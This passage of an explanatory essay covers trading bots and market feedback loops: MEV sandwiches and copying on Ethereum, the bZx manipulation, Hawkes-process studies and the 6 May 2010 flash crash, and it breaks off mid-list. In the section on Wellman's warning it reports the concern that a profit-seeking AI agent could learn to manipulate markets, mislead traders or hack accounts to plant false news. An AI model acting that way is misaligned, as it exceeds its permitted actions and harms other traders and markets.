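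A bot can't be sure of its place in the block. Block producers choose the order of transactions, and by default they put those with higher fees first, so bots bid against each other. Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues recorded nine months of these contests for *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019). In one, on 15 November 2018, two bots competed over an offer to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, which was probably a typing error. Each tried to buy the token from another standing offer and resell it at the higher price, for a gain of 0.79 ETH ($267). They sent 85 bids between them in under 14 seconds. The winning bid, made less than five seconds in, was more than five times the opening bid. The winner paid a fee of about $5, and the loser paid about $1.50 for its failed attempt.

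Some of the people on the other side of these trades wrote to the bots on public comment pages. One asked for the money back to pay for a semester of study, and another claimed to have been trading for a whole village. Daian and colleagues could not verify these claims, but they found that one of the most profitable bots often made money from typing errors.

Daian and colleagues named the broader phenomenon miner extractable value, now called maximal extractable value, or MEV. It is what someone can gain by adding, leaving out or reordering the transactions in a block. In their data, the typical winning bot kept 65% of the revenue from an arbitrage, partly because many opportunities attracted only one bot. Winners usually kept most of the revenue even when bots competed, and the researchers suspected that bots were holding down their bids without any explicit agreement. Competition seems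 to have since stopped bots from keeping so much. According to ESMA's *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), bot operators often pay block producers up to 90% of their revenue, or more.

### The sandwich trade

In a sandwich trade, a bot places one transaction just before a victim's order and another just after it. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC and charges no fees. A trader sends an order to buy ETH with 100,000 USDC. A bot reads the order in the mempool, buys ETH first with 100,000 USDC of its own, and sells it after the trader has bought.

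| Step | Pays | Receives | Left in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot buys | 100,000 USDC | 47.62 ETH | 952.38 ETH and 2,100,000 USDC |
| Victim buys | 100,000 USDC | 43.29 ETH | 909.09 ETH and 2,200,000 USDC |
| Bot sells | 47.62 ETH | 109,502 USDC | 956.71 ETH and 2,090,498 USDC |

The bot makes 9,502 USDC. Without the bot, the victim would have received 47.62 ETH, but instead receives 4.33 ETH less, a loss of about 9%. Those 4.33 ETH stay in the pool, and the bot takes out its USDC profit in their place. The two amounts are worth roughly the same at the pool's prices, so the trade is almost a pure transfer from the victim to the bot.

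If the victim had not traded, the bot would have sold its ETH for exactly the 100,000 USDC it paid. Its whole profit therefore comes from the victim's price impact, as in predatory trading. To model its opponent, a sandwich bot only has to read the size and direction of the victim's trade from the order, which is much easier than detecting a hidden seller from past trades.

Traders can protect themselves by setting a minimum amount they will accept. If the victim in the example won't accept more than 1% below the expected 47.62 ETH, the bot can spend only about 10,300 USDC before the victim's order fails, and its profit drops to about 1,050 USDC. A bot can find the best amount to spend by simulating the victim's order after purchases of different sizes. A tighter limit would protect the victim better, but the order would fail more often when the price moved for reasons unrelated to an attack.

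Real sandwiches tend to be much smaller. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes one from 10 May 2025, in which a bot bought a token called RATO with 1.59 ETH just before a trader spent 0.83 ETH on it. The trader received almost 6% fewer tokens as a result, and the bot then sold and made about $128 before costs. EigenPhi, a firm that tracks such trades, counted an average of more than 4,400 sandwiches a day between October 2022 and September 2024.

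ESMA explains that front-running is illegal in conventional markets because it exploits non-public information and violates a broker's duty to its clients. A sandwich bot has no clients, and the mempool is public, so neither reason clearly applies. The victim still loses money, and ESMA thinks the practice may conflict with the principles of fairness and integrity behind orderly markets.

### Copying a rival's trades

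A bot can also skip the search and copy what a rival has found, because a pending transaction that makes money shows how it does so before it executes. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) describes APE, a program built to measure how much copying is possible. APE runs each pending transaction on its own copy of the blockchain, checks which account ends up with the profit and tries to substitute its own. Traders often guard against this with code that works only for their own account. In that case, APE looks for the part that blocks the copy, builds a version without it and tests that version before sending anything. This takes 0.07 seconds on average.

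APE works without determining why a transaction makes money or estimating what the transaction's owner is trying to do. It can't invent strategies, so it depends entirely on the ones other people find.

Qin and colleagues ran APE on a year of past transactions, ending in July 2022. It could have copied about 70,000 of the 431 million transactions on Ethereum, for a profit of $148.96 million. On BNB Smart Chain, another blockchain, it could have made $42.70 million. These profits are simulated under the assumption that the copier controls the order of transactions and that the victims don't expect to be copied.

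These totals also overstate the profit from copying ordinary traders, because most of the total is money that attackers and careless programmers had exposed. Roughly half of the Ethereum profit, $73.74 million, came from copying 13 known attacks on blockchain finance platforms. Another $28.58 million came from one badly written contract that would have let anyone redirect its deposits. Ordinary arbitrage and similar trades contributed only $8.66 million of the profit from the 100 most profitable copies. Qin and colleagues point out that a block producer could use the same method defensively, by copying a theft before it executes and returning the money to its owner.

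### How much the bots have taken

Estimates of how much money bots have extracted vary widely. Daian and colleagues found more than $6 million of arbitrage up to early 2019, which they meant as a lower bound because they covered only some exchanges and only trades with a guaranteed profit. Qin and colleagues cite an estimate of $540.54 million over 32 months, mostly from sandwiches, arbitrage and liquidations, in which a bot repays a borrower's loan and receives collateral worth more. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the research, cites a later measurement of around $675 million from arbitrage and sandwiches before September 2022, when Ethereum replaced its miners with validators. It also cites a study of more than 11 million blocks that found only $18.41 million in front-running profits.

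These figures cover different periods and kinds of trade, and they were produced by different methods. ESMA says the measurement is hard because one operator may use many anonymous accounts, some of the data are private, and a high fee may mean only that the sender was in a hurry.

None of the totals measures harm. An arbitrage bot brings the prices in two pools into line, which helps the next person to trade there, but investors whose money was in the pool with the outdated price lose money. Sandwiches have no comparable benefit, so losses from them are a better guide to the damage.

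EigenPhi's figures from March 2026 greatly overstate the profits from sandwiches. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on the forum of Flashbots, which develops software for extracting MEV, examined the figures for the previous 30 days. EigenPhi displayed $4.75 million in profits for sandwich bots, but $4.70 million of that came from three trades on which the bots actually made almost nothing. In one of them, the victim had spent $1.44, and EigenPhi reported a loss of $1.79 million. The token charged a 90% fee on every trade, which distorted the calculation.

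With these errors corrected, the average profit per sandwich falls from about $76 to under $1, and the victim's average loss from $98 to $22. The figures imply about 62,000 sandwiches in the month, which cost victims roughly $1.4 million in total. The bots spent about the same amount on fees and kept less than $50,000. Flashbots has an interest in making the problem look small, but its post lists the corrections trade by trade, so others can check them. The losses equal 0.37 basis points of trading volume on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges, so sandwiching now costs the average trader very little, though individuals can still lose a lot.

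One likely reason is that most traders now hide their orders. According to the same post, private channels carry 85% of trades on these exchanges and 95% of the volume. But *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 3,126 victims among private transactions in November and December 2024. A single operator accounted for about 65% of the volume, which suggests that somebody inside the private channels was leaking orders or colluding with the bots. That is still only around 50 victims a day, compared with the thousands of daily sandwiches that EigenPhi had counted until that September. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) looked at rollups, secondary networks that process transactions for Ethereum and keep the queue private, and found no evidence of sustained or economically meaningful sandwich attacks there. If bots could infer hidden orders well, privacy should have made less difference.

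Extracting these profits could also threaten the blockchain itself. When Ethereum relied on miners, a miner who missed a very profitable opportunity could try to rewrite the latest block and take the profit. Zhou and colleagues calculated that this would be profitable for a miner with 10% of the network's computing power if the opportunity was worth more than four times the normal block reward. Ethereum no longer has miners, so the calculation does not directly apply to it now.

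### Predicting the bots

A bot that responds predictably to public orders can itself become a target. In April 2023, two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, made about $25 million in 12 seconds at the expense of sandwich bots. CoinDesk's *How 2 Brothers Allegedly Cheated a Noxious-But-Accepted Ethereum Practice for $25M* (2024) reports that they targeted three bots. When the brothers were due to produce the next block, they sent bait orders that looked profitable to sandwich. The bots bought the tokens ahead of these orders, as in any sandwich. The brothers then replaced the bait orders with their own sales, which left the bots with tokens that were almost worthless.

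In this case, the brothers themselves modeled their opponents. They predicted what the bots would buy and planned a sequence of trades around it. The bots' simulations presumably predicted prices accurately, but they depended on the bot's purchase, the victim's order and the bot's sale all executing together and in that order. The brothers had found a way to prevent this.

US prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with offences including wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. A jury failed to reach a verdict in November 2025. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* reports that Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026. She held that the prosecution had not proved a material false statement, which wire fraud requires. According to BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum*, she reasoned that no trader who sends an order to the public mempool agrees to be sandwiched,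 so the brothers made no promise to the bots by sending the bait orders.

The ruling is fairly narrow. According to Protos' *Code is Law*, the judge did not decide whether the brothers had behaved morally or had broken laws they were not charged under. She also stressed that Ethereum has no terms of use and lacks the safeguards of regulated markets. A court could easily reach a different conclusion about a similar scheme on a stock exchange.

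### From finding opportunities to creating them

The bots described so far mostly look for price gaps that already exist or that a victim is about to cause. A search can also find sequences in which the trader creates the gap. In February 2020, a trader used a single transaction to gain 1,194 ETH ($477,000) through the lending platform bZx, whose lenders lost 4,338 ETH ($1.7 million). According to a reconstruction by Zhou and colleagues, a trader who exchanged ETH for WBTC, a token that tracks Bitcoin, and back again before the attack would have lost a quarter of their money. The attacker first used bZx to place a large bet that shifted the exchange rate between the two assets, and then traded at the distorted rate.

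A program that looked only for loops that were profitable at current prices would have missed this, because the loop becomes profitable only after a first step that earns nothing. The theorem prover found it and showed that the opportunity had existed for 69 days. However, the researchers already knew about the attack and had added two actions to the tool so that it could represent the strategy. The result is therefore good evidence that a search can reconstruct a manipulative sequence, but weaker evidence that it would have found one unprompted. The tool's goal was to end with more ETH, whether by finding a price gap or by causing one, and nobody had told it to manipulate anything.

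The economics of such a search are the basis of a warning from the computer scientist Michael Wellman. In his 2016 talk, Wellman set out four levels of behaviour for an arbitrage program, from the least to the most aggressive:

1. It searches passively for price gaps.
2. It widens gaps by deliberately moving the market, for example by spoofing.
3. It creates new gaps, for example by introducing new financial instruments or splitting up a market.
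4. It maliciously subverts markets.

*The Financial World of AI* (Davey, 2017) reports Wellman's concern that an AI system may learn by itself to move from finding price gaps to creating them. More capable agents might then mislead traders with artificial items, or hack accounts to report false events that move prices. Each of these methods gives the agent another way to make money, so an agent that pursues only profit has a reason to use any it can.

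The bZx strategy belongs at the second level and shows that a program can move up from passive search without changing its goal. The evidence for the upper two levels is much thinner. Davey presents them as possibilities, not as things that any trading program had done. How far a program could go also depends on which actions its designers make available. The theorem prover could only combine the trades and loans on its list, so it could never have published a false news story, even if that had been profitable. An agent that can write messages, open accounts and run its own code is not limited to a short list of actions.

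Sequences of trades are also harder to plan in conventional markets. Many of the blockchain results depend on exact or nearly exact simulations, whereas on a stock exchange every step of a plan relies on a guess about how other people and programs will respond. If a program predicts each response correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it predicts all the responses in a five-trade plan correctly only 59% of the time. Longer plans are less reliable, unless the program can revise them as it goes. Wellman told Davey in 2017 that outsiders did not know how far trading firms had automated market manipulation, because the firms keep their methods secret.

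## How automated orders set off one another

A series of trades can also damage a market without anyone planning it. One program's sale lowers the price, other programs sell in response, and the price falls further. Each program may be following a sensible rule, such as limiting its owner's losses. The programs in the loops described below respond to prices, trading volume or their own firm's holdings, so none of them needs an opponent model.

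### Loops that turn selling into more selling

Stop-loss orders produce the simplest loop. Suppose that selling 1,000 shares of a $50 stock lowers its price by 10 cents, and that investors have left stop-loss orders for 20 shares at every cent below $50. Someone sells 5,000 shares, which lowers the price to $49.50. The fall triggers stop-loss orders for 1,000 shares, which lower the price to $49.40. That triggers orders for another 200 shares, and so on, until the price settles just under $49.38. The stop-loss orders, which investors placed to limit their own losses, made the fall a quarter larger.

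Momentum programs add to the selling in much the same way. A stop-loss order executes only once, but a momentum program can keep selling as long as the price keeps falling. It also buys when the price rises, so it can speed up the recovery.

A market maker can make a price fall worse without selling anything. Suppose a firm is willing to lose $300 on a typical one-minute price swing. If the price usually moves by 10 cents in a minute, the firm can bid for 3,000 shares. If the usual move grows to 20 cents, it can bid for only 1,500. The next sale moves the price further because there are fewer bids, so the firm cuts its bids again.

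*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) measured how quotes changed around 5,140 price moves in US stocks, each of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. The average spread across exchanges rose from 0.24% in the minute before to 0.58% in the minute after, and the number of shares traders offered to buy at the best bid fell by 19%. Liquidity therefore stayed low much longer than the price moves lasted.

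Some execution algorithms sell a fixed share of trading volume, say 10%, so that their orders don't stand out. Suppose other traders trade 90,000 shares a minute, so the algorithm sells 10,000. If market makers buy those shares and resell each one five times, first to one another and the last time to a long-term investor, every share the algorithm sells adds six to the volume instead of one. The algorithm must then sell 22,500 a minute to stay at 10%. With nine resales, no pace would reach 10%, and the algorithm would speed up until it had nothing left to sell. US regulators described a loop of this kind in their report on the crash of 6 May 2010.

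Arbitrage carries a fall from one market to another. Suppose a large sale pushes index futures, which are contracts on the value of a whole share index, 1% below the shares themselves. Arbitrage programs buy the futures and sell the shares until the prices match again, perhaps with both down by 0.5%. This limits the fall in the futures, but it may trigger stop-loss orders on the shares. If the shares then fall further, the programs buy shares and sell futures, which pushes the futures down again. According to *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012), the fall in index futures on 6 May 2010 spread to many other markets through hedging and similar links.

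Prices can also link markets without arbitrage. A market maker in one asset often uses the price of a related asset as a guide. If trading in the related asset becomes erratic, its price is a less reliable guide, so the market maker offers to buy and sell less. This in turn makes the price of the market maker's own asset a worse guide for other market makers. In 2012 work discussed by Golub and colleagues, Cespa and Foucault attribute the 2010 crash to this kind of loop.

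Borrowing can also force traders to sell. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of shares, has borrowed $80 million to buy them, and must keep its own money at 20% or more of its holdings. If the shares fall by 1%, the fund holds $99 million of shares but has only $19 million of its own money, which is enough to support $95 million. It must sell $4 million of shares, which can push the price down further and force more sales. The predators in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model exploit this loop, and unlike the fund, they have to know something about another trader's position.

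### A simple multiplier

Suppose each fall causes a further fall g times its size. A first fall of 1% then causes a fall of g%, which causes one of g²%, and so on. If g is below 1, the total fall in per cent is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

In the stop-loss example, a 1% fall prompts the sale of 1,000 shares, which lowers the price by another 0.2%, so g is 0.2. More generally, g is the number of shares that a 1% fall prompts traders to sell, multiplied by the percentage fall that each share sold causes. The sales from different loops add up, so their values of g also add up. If liquidity halves, each sale moves the price twice as far, and g doubles. The values below are invented to show the effect.

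| Source of selling | g in normal conditions | A 1% fall becomes | g with half the liquidity | A 1% fall becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-loss orders alone | 0.20 | 1.25% | 0.40 | 1.67% |
| Momentum programs alone | 0.15 | 1.18% | 0.30 | 1.43% |
| Forced sales alone | 0.10 | 1.11% | 0.20 | 1.25% |
| All three together | 0.45 | 1.82% | 0.90 | 10% |

A firm that tested its momentum program alone would see little to worry about, even in a thin market. The danger comes from the program's combination with those of other firms, which no single firm can observe. The 10% figure assumes that the first fall is still 1%. If an order of fixed size caused that fall, halving the liquidity would double it to 2%, and the total fall would be 20%.

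This model can explain how a small shock becomes a large fall, but it would predict the size of a crash poorly. It assumes g is constant, although stop-loss orders run out as they execute and market makers may withdraw further as the fall goes on. It has no bargain hunters, so the price never recovers, whereas a flash crash by definition mostly reverses. It leaves out timing, although momentum programs can respond within milliseconds while a fund may have hours to meet its lender's demand. If g is 1 or more, the formula gives no finite answer, but real falls still end because sellers run out, buyers arrive or the exchange halts trading.

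### Measuring self-excitation

Nobody can observe g directly. Researchers instead estimate how often one price change triggers another, using a model called a Hawkes process, which seismologists also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The expected rate of price changes at time t is

r(t) = µ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

where µ is the rate of changes with outside causes, such as news. The sum covers all past changes, at times tᵢ, and φ describes how much each one raises the rate after a given delay. The total area under φ is the branching ratio n, the average number of further changes that one change directly triggers. As *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) shows, each outside cause leads to 1/(1 − n) changes in total, the same formula as the multiplier. If n is 0.75, each outside cause leads to four changes, three of which earlier changes triggered. So n is also the share of changes that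 the market generates by itself.

The branching ratio, n, is calculated from price rises and falls of any size, so a high n doesn't mean a crash is near. A price that moves back and forth between $50.00 and $50.01 all day could have an n of 0.9 and end where it began.

Filimonov and Sornette applied the model to about 24 million price changes from 1998 to 2010 in E-mini futures, which track the S&P 500 index of US shares. They fitted it to windows of 10 to 30 minutes and assumed that the influence of each change fades exponentially. Their estimate of n rose from about 0.3 in 1998–2000 to between 0.7 and 0.8 after 2007. They linked the rise to the growth of algorithmic trading.

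They also compared two large falls in 2010. On 27 April, after a rating agency downgraded Greece's debt, n hardly changed. On 6 May, when the fall and the volume were similar, n rose from its previous average of 0.72 to 0.95. By 14:30 that day, before the trading rate jumped, it was already above the 95th percentile of its usual range. One reading in twenty is that high by definition, so this one apparent early warning is little evidence of how often such warnings would be false.

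Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, disputed the upward trend. They worked at the investment firm Capital Fund Management and studied the same futures from 1998 to 2011. They let the influence of a price change fade much more slowly and fitted the model to two months of data at a time. Their estimate of n stayed close to 1 throughout. At 1, the critical value, a chain of triggered changes no longer reliably dies out quickly.

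To explain the difference, Hardiman and colleagues simulated markets in which n was always 1 and only the speed of reactions increased. When they analysed the simulated data in 30-minute windows, as Filimonov and Sornette had done, their estimates of n rose in a similar way. As reactions became faster, more of them fell within the same window as the orders that triggered them. On this account, automation made feedback faster but did not increase the total amount of it.

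In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied that long samples create a different error. Suppose price changes are frequent after a news release and rare at lunchtime, and no change triggers another. A model that assumes a steady flow of outside causes will treat the busy period as a chain reaction. Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events whose rate occasionally shifted, and the fitted n was close to 1 although the true value was 0.

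*Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014), by Hardiman and Bouchaud, gives a simpler way to estimate n, using only the mean and variance of the number of price changes per period. Over long periods, the variance divided by the mean approaches 1/(1 − n)², so a variance 25 times the mean implies that n is 0.8. This method again put n near 1. But a burst of news also increases the variance, which raises the estimate of n even without self-excitation. Hardiman and Bouchaud warned that real markets may be too complicated for the model.

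The dispute remains unsettled. Sornette, Wehrli and Wheatley (2020), in *Scale-, Time- and Asset-Dependence of Hawkes Process Estimates*, allowed for changes in outside activity and found that n was usually far from 1 and depended little on the length of the window. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* treats a fitted n of exactly 1 as a sign of shifting conditions, a badly chosen model or a numerical problem, rather than of a critical market.

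The way price changes are recorded can also inflate estimates of triggering. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, studied eight heavily traded US stocks using the official feed of quotes from all exchanges. When a price rises by one cent, a new bid on one exchange often reaches the feed just before another exchange's updated ask. The feed then records two half-cent moves less than a millisecond apart, and in the fitted model the first appears to have triggered the second. About half of the recorded changes in such stocks came from short-lived states like this. The uncorrected data implied about three times as much triggering within one second as the corrected data. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so this error doesn't affect the original dispute.

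Estimates also differ on whether feedback strengthens under stress, as the multiplier model suggests it would. In *Extended State-dependent Hawkes Process for Limit Order Books* (2026), the branching ratio briefly exceeds 1 when the order book is out of balance and is about 0.86 when it is stable. But *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) reports that self-excitation in a power market was close to critical in both calm and stressed conditions, with a difference of only 0.0025 between them. The studies cover different markets and define stress differently, so both could be right.

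Even an accurate n would overstate how much algorithms react to one another. If one execution algorithm splits an order into 100 pieces, the later pieces can look like responses to the earlier ones, although a single trader planned them all. Filimonov and Sornette include such splitting among the sources of self-excitation. The model uses only the times of price changes, so n can't show whether any program had an opponent model.

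### Price moves too fast for people

Some price moves end before a person could react, so they are an obvious place to look for loops between algorithms. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, found 18,520 such moves in US stocks between 2006 and 2011, more than ten per trading day across the market. They counted cases where a price moved at least ten times in a row in one direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds.

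Moves that lasted longer than about a second followed a power law, meaning that larger moves were rarer by a predictable amount. The pattern broke down when Johnson and colleagues included falls shorter than about 650 milliseconds or rises shorter than about 950. They noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. They concluded that only algorithms set prices during these shorter moves.

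One explanation is that fast algorithms crowd into the same few strategies. In a model of this, each agent looks at the last m price moves, up or down, and uses whichever of its strategies has worked best recently. There are 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. Fast programs have little time to process information, so m is small. If m is 3, there are only 16 strategies, and 1,600 agents would average 100 to a strategy. Agents using the same strategy then buy or sell together without intending to. In a crowded market, having 100 times as many agents makes price swings about 100 times as large, but in an uncrowded one it makes them only about ten times as large.

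The model's agents react to past prices and don't model one another. The model produces sudden crashes and recoveries, but this shows only that crowding is a possible cause. Johnson and colleagues had no data on who sent the orders and acknowledged that they might need such data to rule out other explanations.

Golub and colleagues examined the 5,140 price moves from September to November 2008 and May 2010, more than a quarter of the total, and blamed intermarket sweep orders together with a gap in US trading rules. The rules protect the best quote on each exchange but not the quotes behind it. Suppose exchanges A and B each have a bid for 100 shares at $50.00. B's next bid is for 5,000 shares at $49.99, while A's next bid is at $49.50. A trader using an intermarket sweep order can sell 100 shares on B to satisfy the rules and send the rest to A, where the price drops by 1% even though B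 still has a bid for 5,000 shares at $49.99.

On 7 October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell by 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds and then returned to their previous level. All but the first of the 58 trades in the fall were marked as sweep orders. Golub and colleagues attributed 68% of the moves to sweep orders and 5% to exchanges' automatic routing of orders, which can have the same effect. They left 28% unclassified.

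Traders can use sweep orders to buy as well as to sell, so these orders could cause both rises and falls. Golub and colleagues counted 2,760 rises and 2,380 falls. Johnson and colleagues had argued that rules were an unlikely cause because rises were about as common as falls, but that argument only works against a rule that applies just to falling prices.

Still, the mark on a trade doesn't identify its sender, so several programs responding to one another could have sent some of these sweeps. In 38% of the moves, traders seem to have cancelled the best displayed quotes before anyone could trade against them, which could mean market makers were withdrawing. Golub and colleagues thought high-frequency traders were probably responsible for the moves, but inferred this from the speed of the trades and who has access to sweep orders.

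*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) further supports the single-order explanation. In at least 60% of the ultrafast moves studied, one market order caused the largest part of the price change. Fewer than 40% of the moves reversed completely within the next 100 trades, so some may not count as flash crashes. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared several years of US data and concluded that liquidity plays a dominant role in causing such moves. Large orders hitting a thin book therefore probably caused most ultrafast moves, with no chain reaction needed to start them. Loops between algorithms may explain some of the rest.

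### High-frequency traders in extreme moves

*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) used data that separate high-frequency traders from everyone else. It found that these firms on average supplied liquidity during extreme price moves, buying when others were selling heavily and selling when others were buying. It found little evidence that they caused the moves. The data covered Nasdaq trading in 2008 and 2009, including the worst months of the financial crisis, according to *Academic Paper Asserts Benefits of High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, which summarises an earlier draft.

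The reassuring result held only when a single stock moved. When several stocks made extreme moves at once, high-frequency traders took more liquidity than they supplied. This is probably because a firm that buys one falling stock can offset the risk by selling related ones, but this stops working when everything falls together. The average result is therefore a poor guide to how these traders behave in a market-wide crash, when liquidity matters most.

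Researchers disagree even about shorter and smaller episodes. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied 74 Nasdaq stocks from 2008 to 2010 and found that high-frequency traders made extreme moves lasting 1.5 seconds significantly worse, while other traders helped prices to recover. The evidence was ambiguous when they used Johnson and Golub's definition of an ultrafast move, so whether high-frequency traders appear to worsen such moves depends partly on how researchers identify them.

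It is also unclear whether market makers hold back because they have run out of capacity to buy or because they are deliberately waiting for a better price. Brogaard and others tested these explanations in 2020, and Quantpedia's *Market Makers and Extreme Price Movements* reports that the results favoured deliberate waiting. If so, more capital might not bring market makers back sooner. A program that holds back may be using an opponent model to estimate how much others still have to sell, or it may only be waiting for the price to stop falling.

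## The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, several of these loops ran at the same time in the US futures and stock markets. Share indices that were already down by more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated. Their staffs published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that September, and the blog Can Turtles Fly reprinted the executive summary in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The commissions themselves took no position on the findings.

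### Conditions before the large sale

The day began with bad news about European government debt. The cost of insuring against a Greek default rose, and at about 1 p.m. Eastern time the euro began to fall sharply. Around then, the New York Stock Exchange began automatically pausing trading in individual shares much more often than usual. By 2:30 the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility, had risen 22.5% since the market opened.

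Buyers were also withdrawing. By 2:30, standing bids for E-mini futures had fallen from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion, so a large sale would probably push the price down about twice as far as it would have that morning. Bids for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, had fallen from about $275 million to $220 million.

SEC (2010) slides from later that month give preliminary figures for how far prices were below the previous day's close.

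| Measure | 2:00 | 2:40 | 2:45–2:47 | 3:00 | 4:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini | 1.8% | 4.4% | 9.2% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| SPY | 1.8% | 4.5% | 10.1% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| S&P 500 index | 1.8% | 4.4% | 8.6% | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| Dow Jones index | 1.5% | 3.9% | 9.2% | 5.0% | 3.3% |

Almost half of the E-mini's fall had happened by 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the crash, and most of that earlier loss remained at the close. The flash crash was therefore a second, temporary fall during an otherwise ordinary day of losses.

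### The order to sell 75,000 contracts

At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Officials identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to a *New York Times* article that Can Turtles Fly quotes. The company said it had feared the European crisis would spread to the United States. It used an execution algorithm from Barclays Capital but chose the settings itself.

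Those settings made the algorithm sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It would therefore sell faster whenever trading volume rose, even if the price was collapsing.

The size of the order can't fully explain what followed. Two other single-day sales in the E-mini over the previous year had been at least as large, one of them for the same company. For that earlier sale, the company combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May.

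| Time | Events in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | The price falls by about 3%, and high-frequency traders aggressively sell about 2,000 contracts |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The price falls by another 1.7%, to its low of 1,056 |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then climbs |
| 2:51 | The algorithm finishes selling |
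| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to its level before the drop |

High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts the algorithm sold, and at one point they held about 3,300. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand in total, so they soon began to sell too. Their trading raised the volume, and the algorithm responded by selling faster, even though long-term buyers and arbitrageurs had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

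In the 14 seconds before the low, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. CFTC and SEC staff compared this to a game of hot potato. Hardly any of these trades brought in a buyer who wanted to keep the contracts. By 2:45:28, standing buy orders had dropped to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the algorithm still had about 40,000 contracts to sell.

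### The pause and the recovery

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, halts trading if a chain of stop-loss orders would otherwise move the price too far. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) gives the limit as 6 index points, or about 0.6% of the price at the time. During the five-second halt on 6 May, traders could place, change and cancel orders, but no orders could execute. The exchange then reopened the market with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day. By then, some of the selling pressure had eased and more buyers had appeared.

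The algorithm sold its remaining contracts in less than six minutes, at more than twice its average rate before the pause, yet the price rose rapidly as it sold. Fast selling that ignored the price was therefore not enough to keep the market falling once other traders were willing to buy.

The pause may not have been the only reason buyers came back. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, found that public reports of some SPY trades arrived later and later as the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports carried a label marking them as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders who saw outdated prices mixed with current ones may have stopped trading until the label let them tell the two apart. But the frantic trading could equally have caused the delays, and Aldrich and colleagues call their observations preliminary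 and tenuous.

### The spread to individual shares

Arbitrageurs carried the fall from futures to shares by buying E-mini contracts and selling SPY or the underlying shares. SPY and the E-mini both fell by about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. At about 2:45, many market makers' programs stopped trading because prices had moved beyond their preset limits.

People at these firms then had to decide whether to restart. Some suspected the prices were wrong, while others feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. They also worried that exchanges would later cancel some of their trades and leave them with unwanted positions. Some firms quoted wider spreads or smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew completely. A few switched to manual trading but could follow only some of their usual shares. Each firm was protecting itself sensibly, but together they removed most of the bids for some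 shares.

Small investors' orders made the shortage worse. Firms that normally filled these orders themselves began sending most of them to the public exchanges. Many were stop-loss orders that the fall had triggered. For some, the only prices available were stub quotes, which are so far from the market price that nobody expects to trade at them. Market makers used stub quotes to meet the requirement to quote both buying and selling prices without having to trade.

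During the crash, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Aldrich and colleagues quote an account of Accenture shares falling from $39.98 at 2:46 p.m. to one cent at 2:49, then returning to $39.51 by 2:50. Most shares were back to reasonable prices by about 3:00, once firms had checked their data and resumed trading.

That evening, the exchanges and FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds. This was roughly three in every thousand trades in those 20 minutes, based on the SEC's preliminary count of about 7.1 million. More than 98% of the shares traded changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

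The 60% rule left some investors with heavy losses. Suppose a stop-loss order sold 100 shares that were worth $40 each at 2:40. A sale at $15 would be cancelled, but a sale at $17 would stand, and the investor would receive $2,300 less than the shares were worth at 2:40. The regulators' summary doesn't include a total for such losses.

### What high-frequency traders did

The public record of trades doesn't identify who made them. Kirilenko and colleagues obtained confidential records that linked every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May to the accounts on both sides. More than 15,000 accounts had traded. To pick out those that bought and sold all day without building up a large position, they looked at each account's behaviour on 3–5 May and applied three tests:

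- It traded at least ten contracts on one or more of the three days.
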